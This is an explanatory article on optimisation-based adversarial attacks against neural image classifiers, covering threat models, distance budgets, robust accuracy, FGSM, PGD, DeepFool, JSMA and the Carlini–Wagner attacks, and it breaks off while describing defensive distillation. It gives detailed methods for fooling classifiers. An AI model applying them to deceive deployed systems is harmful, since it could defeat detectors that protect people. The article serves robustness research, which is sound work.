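# Optimisation-based attacks on neural classifiers and the training data needed to resist them

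## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give it the wrong label. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) shows altered photographs next to the originals, with the differences magnified tenfold to make them visible. The network under attack labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

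Researchers have since proposed many defences, and stronger attacks have broken many of them. The strongest attacks are optimisation-based, meaning that the attacker writes the search for a damaging change as a minimisation or maximisation problem and solves it numerically, step by step. We ask why such attacks defeat defences that had looked strong. The best-documented case is defensive distillation, which trains a network on the smoothed output probabilities of an earlier network. We also ask whether a classifier needs more training data to resist attack than to be accurate on ordinary images.

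### From pixels to labels

An image classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a label. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), each scaled to between 0 and 1. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the smallest step on the scaled range is 1/255.

A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. In the simplest design each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple non-linear function; training sets the weights and constants. At the end comes one score per class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)$ for an input $x$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

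$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of classes, and the classifier's label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying every logit by ten raises the first probability above 0.9999 but leaves the label unchanged, so a network can appear far more certain without classifying any input differently.

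Anyone who knows a classifier's weights can compute the gradient of an output with respect to the input, which is how fast that output rises or falls as each pixel value changes. Most attacks use this gradient to adjust the image, much as training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

Nearly all the evidence comes from four image collections. MNIST has 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, and Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* divides them into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN has colour images of house-number digits from Google Street View, also 32×32 pixels. JuliaHub's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* lists 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 extra ones. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000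 classes, and they are larger than the images in the other three collections.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

An untargeted attack on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ succeeds if it finds a nearby image $x'$ that the network classifies as anything other than $y$. If $x$ shows a 3, any other label will do. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, such as 8. Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat targeted attacks as more powerful in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the C&W attack.

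A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls white-box assumptions very strong but says the main reason to make them is to test a system against the worst case. Keeping the architecture and weights secret also gives only limited protection because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker can train a substitute network by querying the target, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the target.

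Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without solving an optimisation problem. White-box tests therefore measure how a classifier performs against a worst-case attacker, but provide little information about how often anyone attacks it.

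### Distance and the perturbation budget

"Nearby" needs a measure, and the literature mostly uses three. L0 distance counts the pixels that differ. L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Two changes to a four-pixel greyscale image show that they can disagree:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
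|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The single large change is smaller than the spread-out change when measured by L0 or L2, but larger when measured by L∞. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three norms perfectly measures what people see as similar.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may move an input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended classifiers, set it at 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32×3 = 3,072 such values. If all of them change by the full 8 steps, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

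Croce and colleagues choose budgets small enough that an image's true label should stay the same. They call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker could also rotate an image or shift its colours. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images, and that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over to larger ones. The detection argument is weaker than it sounds, because the benchmark's attacks are not designed to avoid detectors, and NIST cites work in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods. The 8/255 convention has held, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) still follows a protocol that uses this budget on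 the full test set.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the two kinds of bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. For $N$ test images $x_k$ with labels $y_k$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{k : C(x_k+\delta)=y_k \text{ for every allowed } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

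An attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be far lower. In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 listed an undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

Defences usually lower clean accuracy too. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 defended models from that leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or a related architecture. The defended models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

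Robust accuracy is hard to measure because its definition covers every altered image within the budget. If pixel values must stay whole numbers, a single CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ of these, too many to check. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. So researchers bound the true value from above and below.

The robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy. Each adversarial example the attack finds proves that the classifier fails on that image, but when the attack finds none, it may have been too weak. A better attack can therefore lower the measured accuracy but not raise it. Some attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, look for the smallest change that fools the classifier and report its size. That size is also an upper bound, because the attack may have missed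 a smaller change.

Some methods can certify, for a given image, that no change within the budget alters the label. These proofs give a lower bound on robustness, because they often rely on loose approximations and the classifier may be robust on images that the method fails to certify. Croce and colleagues report that certified figures often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for networks that were not trained to be certifiable.

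One leaderboard entry has both a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy, 32.24%, and an upper bound from attacks, 32.64%. The true value therefore lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points, or about 40 of the 10,000 test images. Few networks can be measured this precisely, and making that possible here reduced clean accuracy to only 44.73%.

For most models, we have only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower it, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra operation to an already defended network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to that operation cut the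 figure to 73.10% and moved the model to second place. In July 2026, Bunzel still called it the most robust model and gave the higher figure.

### Spam filters, blind spots and straight lines

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before they attacked deep networks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and added words typical of legitimate mail.

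In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find such changes automatically: Biggio and colleagues, for linear models and small neural networks among others, and Szegedy and colleagues, for deep image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", looked for the shortest change $r$ that produces a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

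The last condition keeps all $n$ pixel values within their legal range. On MNIST, the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. Changes with a root mean square of 0.063 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but half of them were still classified correctly.

The same changes also worked, to a degree, on other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. One network misclassified 5.9% of the images made to fool the other, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates rose to 43% and 2.7%.

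"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) proposed that deep networks have "blind spots". On this view, adversarial examples sit in small pockets of the input space, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but scattered so densely that one lies close to nearly every image, like the rational numbers among the reals.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the reverse: networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Consider a linear score $w^\top x$ with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can move every input value by ε in the direction that raises the score, $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The score then grows by

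$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

With a fixed budget per pixel, an attacker can change the score more when the input has more pixels. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight at plus or minus 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the attacker can move the score by about 9.6. If the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.17.

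Szegedy and colleagues' experiments had shown that linear classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which is hard to explain if extreme non-linearity is the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image steadily along one adversarial direction and found that the wrong labels held over long unbroken stretches, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. When a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

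The dispute matters for defences because, if adversarial examples came from overfitting, a smoother way of training might remove them. Carlini and Wagner describe this as part of the hope behind defensive distillation. They thought the linear account appeared to be true, which made the failure of distillation less surprising. The linear account is probably incomplete. Goodfellow and colleagues said that it left some of the shared mistakes unexplained, and in 2025 NIST mentioned another possible cause, that networks rely on image features that do not match human perception.

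The linear account also does not imply that resistance is impossible. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, but ordinary training does not require it to. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its training images, is the main attempt to add that requirement.

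### Sample complexity

Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner has to find it from a limited number of examples. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error with high probability. For example, it could be the number of labelled digits a learner needs so that, in 99 out of 100 random draws of that many digits, the resulting classifier mislabels at most 5% of new ones. The guarantee is probabilistic because any single draw can be unlucky.

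For robust sample complexity, a new digit counts as an error if any change within the budget leads to a wrong label. A classifier that meets this standard also meets the ordinary one, so for the same target error, robust sample complexity is at least as large as ordinary sample complexity. Researchers disagree about whether it is strictly larger, and by how much.

The amount of training data needed for robustness can depend on where the images come from, the attacker's budget and the learning method. A proof may cover one data distribution or all of them, and one algorithm or every possible learner. An experiment is narrower because it tests particular methods on particular data. If adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images produces a network that attacks can still fool, a different method might still have succeeded with the same images.

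## How optimisation-based attacks are designed and tested

As an image changes, a classifier's label stays the same until the image crosses a boundary between classes. The label's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gives an attacker no direction in which to search for the smallest change that alters the label. Attackers instead follow the gradient of a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the network's training loss or the difference between two logits.

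*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack searches within a fixed distance ε of the original image for the point where the network's error is largest. A minimum-norm attack searches for the nearest image that the network misclassifies. An attacker can also search for the nearest such image by running a fixed-budget attack repeatedly. The attacker doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until one value has failed and another has succeeded, then repeatedly halves the interval between them.

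### L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method and PGD

The minimum-norm attack of Szegedy and colleagues moves the requirement about the label into the quantity to minimise:

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}_l(x+r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $\mathrm{loss}_l$ is usually the cross-entropy for the chosen wrong label $l$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to $l$. The constant $c$ sets how much weight distance has relative to the loss. The attack is named after L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. Szegedy and colleagues repeated the minimisation with different values of $c$ to find a close image that the network labels $l$. This procedure would give the exact answer for a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is approximate.

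Repeated minimisation is slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues wanted something cheap enough to use during training. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

$J(x,y)$ is the training loss for the correct label $y$. The attack changes every pixel value by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst-case change derived earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network classifying all ten MNIST digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered with the same budget.

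For a deep network the formula is only an approximation, because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss close to $x$ and the step may go well beyond that. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that FGSM's error rates on ImageNet stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. An attack that took many small steps fooled the network more than 99% of the time.

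*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes two such iterated attacks. The basic version takes repeated small gradient sign steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. The other version targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of dog to another, whereas this one can change it from a dog to an aeroplane.

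Projected gradient descent (PGD) puts the same procedure in general form:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{S}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of legal images within ε of the original, α is the step size, and $\Pi_S$ moves a point to the nearest member of $S$. Under L∞, the projection clips each pixel value separately. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 3/255, a pixel value that rises three times in a row would be 9/255 above where it started, and the projection brings it back to 8/255. Under L2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole change if it grows longer than ε.

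The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that the basic iterated attack is the L∞ version of PGD. In practice, PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used random starts to check whether the search was getting stuck. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each example they examined, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that the runs ended at similarly high losses. Madry and colleagues took this as a sign that a network able to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They extrapolated this from the networks they tested and did not prove it, and it is least safe to assume for a network whose gradients are uninformative.

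### A linear example, DeepFool and JSMA

A two-pixel image shows what the nearest adversarial example looks like. Suppose both pixels have the value 0.9, and the logit of the correct class leads that of the only other class by 5. If the lead changes linearly with gradient (3, 4), then after a change $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ it is

$$g = 5 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2,$$

and the label flips where $g$ reaches zero.

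Under L2, the shortest path to that line is perpendicular to it, against the gradient. The distance is the lead divided by the Euclidean length of the gradient, 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1, and the change is (−0.6, −0.8). Under L∞, the smallest change that reaches the line lowers both pixels equally. Lowering both by $s$ reduces the lead by $7s$, so the distance is 5/7, or about 0.71. Under L0, the distance is 2 because changing either pixel alone is not enough. Even turning the second one fully black removes only 3.6 of the lead.

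DeepFool, an untargeted L2 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, applies the perpendicular step to networks that are not linear. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) gives the step as

$$\eta = -\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x).$$

In the example this is −(5/25)(3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), so a single step reaches the boundary. A real network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current image, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. It usually needs fewer than ten steps, but it stops at the first adversarial example it finds and does not look for a closer one.

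The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, is designed to change as few pixels as possible. It computes how every logit responds to every pixel. For each pair of pixels $p$ and $q$, it adds up the effect on the target class, $\alpha_{pq}$, and the combined effect on all the other classes, $\beta_{pq}$. Among the pairs with positive $\alpha_{pq}$ and negative $\beta_{pq}$, it picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha_{pq}\beta_{pq}$ and changes both pixels to an extreme value. It repeats this process until the label changes or it has altered too many pixels. The JSMA-Z variant uses logits, and JSMA-F uses softmax probabilities.

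JSMA's search over pairs of values takes a great deal of computation on large images. A 299×299 colour image has 268,203 values, and Carlini and Wagner estimate that each step takes about $2^{36}$ operations. They could not run JSMA on ImageNet, and its success rate fell sharply when they removed the search over pairs.

### The C&W L2 attack

The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner keeps the penalty idea behind L-BFGS but changes almost every other part. For a target label $t$, it needs a function $f$ that falls to zero when the network assigns that label. They chose a difference of logits:

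$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

If the target class has a logit of 2 and the highest logit among the other classes is 7, then $f$ is 5. With the confidence parameter κ set to 0, $f$ stops falling once the two logits are equal, so moving further from the original image does not lower it any more. With κ = 20, $f$ keeps falling until the target's logit is 20 higher than any other.

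A large lead for the wrong class, set by κ, helps an attacker who has to build the image on one network and use it against another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training set. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. They used κ = 0 when looking for the smallest change.

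The attack then minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta),$$

where $c$ is the weight on the label term instead of on the distance.

The two-pixel example shows why the choice of $c$ matters. Moving a distance $d$ straight towards the boundary leaves a lead of $5-5d$, so the attack minimises $d^2 + c(5-5d)$. Descent stops where the slope, $2d-5c$, is zero, which is at $d=2.5c$. With $c=0.2$ it stops halfway to the boundary, and the image keeps its correct label. Descent reaches the boundary, at $d=1$, only if $c$ is at least 0.4. For a linear network, this threshold is twice the lead divided by the squared length of the gradient, so it differs from image to image. For a nonlinear network, the attacker has no formula for it.

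Setting $c$ very high does not solve the problem, because a computer takes steps of finite size and can overshoot the boundary. In exact mathematics, any value above 0.4 gives the right answer here, since $f$ is zero beyond the boundary and the distance term pulls the image back. But with $c=100$ and a step size of 0.01, the first step of plain gradient descent moves the image a distance of 5, which is five times too far. The image takes about 80 more steps to return to the boundary, then overshoots again. On a curved network, the first step may also land near a different and more distant part of the boundary.

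Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. On MNIST, attacks with $c$ below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with $c$ above 1 always succeeded but found images farther from the original. In 70% of cases, the smallest working $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best they found with any $c$, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. It does this by searching over a new variable $w$ and setting each pixel to

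$$x_i+\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big).$$

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so any $w_i$ gives a legal pixel. Values of −2, 0 and 2 give pixels of about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. The minimisation now has no constraints, so the attacker can use any standard optimiser. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each variable. Ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, found equally good solutions but took much longer.

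Gradient descent can still settle in a poor local minimum, so the attack runs from several random starting points near the original image. Finally, the attack rounds the pixel values to ones that an image file can store, which can undo a very small change. When this happens, it changes one pixel value at a time until the classifier gives the image the target label again. This repair never failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Earlier attacks mostly ignored rounding, which mattered less for them because their changes were larger.

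### The L0 and L∞ versions

L0 distance counts the changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. The C&W L0 attack therefore uses the L2 attack to eliminate pixels. It starts by allowing every pixel to change and finds an L2 adversarial example. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of $f$ at that pixel, to estimate how much the change helps, and permanently restores the least helpful pixel to its original value. This repeats until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. Carlini and Wagner found that the simpler rule of restoring the pixel with the smallest change led to L0 distances 1.5 times as large. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

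L∞ distance has a gradient, but only for the pixel with the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The penalty applies only to the first, so descent reduces that one and leaves the second free to grow. At the next step the two swap roles, and the search can alternate between them without making progress. The C&W L∞ attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold τ:

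$$\text{minimise } c\,f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i-\tau,\,0)$$

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack gets every change below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and continues the search from the current solution. If it cannot get every change below τ, the search ends. The L0 and L∞ attacks both start with a very low $c$ and double it until the attack succeeds.

### Testing the choice of objective

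The logit difference was one of seven candidates for $f$. Carlini and Wagner combined each candidate with three ways of keeping pixels legal and tested the combinations on 1,000 instances. For each one they ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$, with 10,000 Adam steps per round. They report the MNIST results and say that the ranking on CIFAR-10 was the same. These are the average-case results, for a target class chosen at random, using the tanh substitution:

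| Objective | Mean L2 distance of successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| Difference of probabilities | 3.22 | 44% |
| Difference of probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| Target's probability, up to 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Difference of logits | 3.47 | 100% |
| Difference of logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

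Among the objectives that always succeeded, the difference of logits found the closest adversarial examples. The difference of probabilities had the lowest mean distance overall, but its mean excludes the 56% of attacks that failed, which were probably the harder ones.

Carlini and Wagner explain the result by following a straight line from an image to its adversarial example. Along this line, the target's logit rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, but the softmax makes the target's probability follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For example, if there are two classes and the target's logit trails by 14, its probability is about one in a million, and raising the logit by 1 adds less than two in a million. When the logits are equal, the same increase takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.73.

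No single $c$ works at both ends of such a curve. At the original image, the gradient is so small that only an enormous $c$ can outweigh the distance term and start the search. Once the image has changed a little, the gradient grows exponentially, and the same $c$ drives the search towards the target class almost regardless of distance. For the objective based on the target's probability, the average $c$ was about a million. Carlini and Wagner also found that the average gradient of the cross-entropy objective was $2^{-20}$ at the original images and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial examples. The gradient of a logit difference varies much less during the search, so one $c$ can work throughout.

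The evidence against cross-entropy itself is weaker. Its printed formula has the wrong sign for a targeted attack, since minimising it would make the target class less likely. The printed formula for the logarithm of the target's probability is also wrong, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. The natural correction is $-\log(2F(x')_t)$, which differs from the target's cross-entropy only by a constant, yet it performed nearly as well as the logit difference. Carlini and Wagner describe a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst objectives, but in the table above, the objectives that always succeeded differ by about 25%.

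The method of keeping pixels legal mattered less. One alternative, which Carlini and Wagner call projected gradient descent, clips the pixels to the legal range after each step, rather than projecting onto a perturbation budget. They expected this to interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, but with the logit difference it gave a mean distance of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 of the tanh substitution. The other alternative clips pixels only when evaluating $f$, and gave a mean distance of 4.11. With this method, a pixel can drift far outside the legal range, where the gradient of $f$ is zero and so does not move it back.

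### Comparison with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their three attacks with JSMA, DeepFool, FGSM and iterated gradient sign. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. For both gradient sign methods, they searched for the smallest ε that worked, which made the comparison fairer to these methods because they were designed for a fixed ε.

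The gains were largest for the L2 and L0 attacks. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success, the C&W L2 attack needed a mean distance of 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, it needed 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. For random targets on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the better JSMA variant changed 45. On ImageNet, where JSMA could not run, the L0 attack always succeeded, changing an average of 48 pixels when untargeted and 5,200 when the target was the least likely class.

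For L∞, the results were much closer. In the table below, "easiest" means the wrong class that required the smallest change, and "hardest" means the one that required the largest. The corresponding ImageNet rows show untargeted attacks and attacks targeting the least likely class.

| Data and target | C&W L∞ | Iterated gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
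| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, least likely | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Carlini and Wagner's figures do not quite support their claim that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier ones for every distance and every dataset. Iterated gradient sign needed a smaller change on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, and the two methods tied on untargeted ImageNet attacks. The C&W attack lowers its threshold by a tenth at a time, which may be too coarse for changes this small. Its success rate was 100% throughout, whereas iterated gradient sign failed on 1% or 2% of the targeted ImageNet attacks.

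Carlini and Wagner say that they could give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change nobody could see. Flipping that bit changes a pixel value by about 0.0039, which matches the mean distance for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do. The mean was 0.006 for a random target label, about one and a half times as large, and 0.01 for the least likely label, about two and a half times as large. The averages therefore support the claim for untargeted attacks, but not for attacks that aim for a chosen label.

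The smaller distances took more computation. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is no obstacle for an attacker altering one image, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to test a defence on 10,000 images or train a network on freshly attacked ones.

### Faster searches and smaller changes

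Later attacks need much less computation for the search. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. The 20 rounds of 10,000 steps in Carlini and Wagner's design experiment would take about 400,000 passes. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close its distances came to the smallest any attack found, with 100% meaning it matched the best result on every image.

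Even with so few passes, the C&W L2 attack scored 96.0% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, against 98.9% for the best attack. The gap was wider on some defended networks, such as one trained for certifiable robustness, where the best C&W version scored 60.3% and the leading attack 88.7%. The C&W L∞ attack did badly, averaging 62.5% over five CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 62.9% for FGSM with a search over ε and 97.6% for the leading attack. Because Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the C&W attacks to fit the limit, these scores reflect the attacks' speed as well as how small a perturbation they could eventually find.

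C&W L2 scores on the undefended network also varied with the software library that supplied the attack, from 65.3% to 96.0%. A poor implementation of a good attack can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

Most of the top attacks in the comparison rescale the gradient so that its size no longer determines the length of the step. This helps with the problem that Carlini and Wagner found in probability-based objectives, because after rescaling, a gradient of $2^{-20}$ moves the image as far as a gradient of $2^{-1}$, unless the computer has already rounded the smaller one to zero. The top attacks also shorten their steps as the search goes on, and few of them use Adam.

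Some newer attacks also avoid the search over $c$. FMN (fast minimum-norm) keeps a current radius around the original image, shrinking it when it finds an adversarial example and expanding it when it does not, so one run replaces many. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built the same idea into an improved form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Their version starts with a gradient-based estimate of the distance to the boundary. For the two-pixel example, this linear estimate would be 1 under L2 and 5/7 under L∞, both of which are exact.

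PGD can waste computation when it runs for a fixed number of steps. If the step size is constant and the search returns to an image it has already visited, every later step repeats an earlier one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes ending such runs early.

Scionis and colleagues then looked for the best combination of attacks for a given number of passes. They used 17 defended networks to choose combinations from seven minimum-norm methods, none of them a C&W attack. They tested these combinations on 13 other networks and compared the results with those of AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard test. Under L2, a combination limited to 4,000 passes came at least as close as AutoAttack to the smallest known changes on 12 of the 13 networks. AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 passes.

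At the usual L2 budgets, Scionis and colleagues' 12,000-pass combination lowered measured robust accuracy by a further 1.5 percentage points on average, and on one ImageNet network from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L∞ there was little room for improvement, and AutoAttack remained ahead by an average of 0.2 points. The researchers suggest this is because most attacks and defences have concentrated on L∞. All seven of their methods need useful gradients, so they warn that the combinations cannot reliably test a defence that hides its gradients or includes steps without gradients.

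## The experiments that defeated defensive distillation

The designers of defensive distillation meant it to make a network smoother, but it hid the network's gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that distillation cut the success rate of JSMA, an attack that changes as few pixels as possible, from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST. Later experiments showed that distilled networks still had adversarial examples close to almost every image, and that the older attacks had missed them for reasons largely unrelated to robustness.

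### The defence in four steps

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, so that the small one can run on a device such as a phone. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size. Both use a softmax with an extra constant, the temperature $T$:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The logits of 2, 1 and 0 that gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 earlier give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at $T=100$. The procedure has four steps:

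1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record the probabilities it gives. These are the soft labels.
3. Train another network of the same design, the distilled network, on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the distilled network to classify new images.

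A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. For a badly written 7, the teacher might give a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, while the ordinary label records only that the digit is a 7. Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on soft labels to fit individual images less tightly, so that small changes to an image would affect its output less.

They also had an argument from calculus. The gradient of class $i$'s probability, which measures its sensitivity to each pixel, is

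$$\nabla F_i = \frac{1}{T}\,F_i\Big(\nabla Z_i - \sum_{l} F_l\,\nabla Z_l\Big).$$

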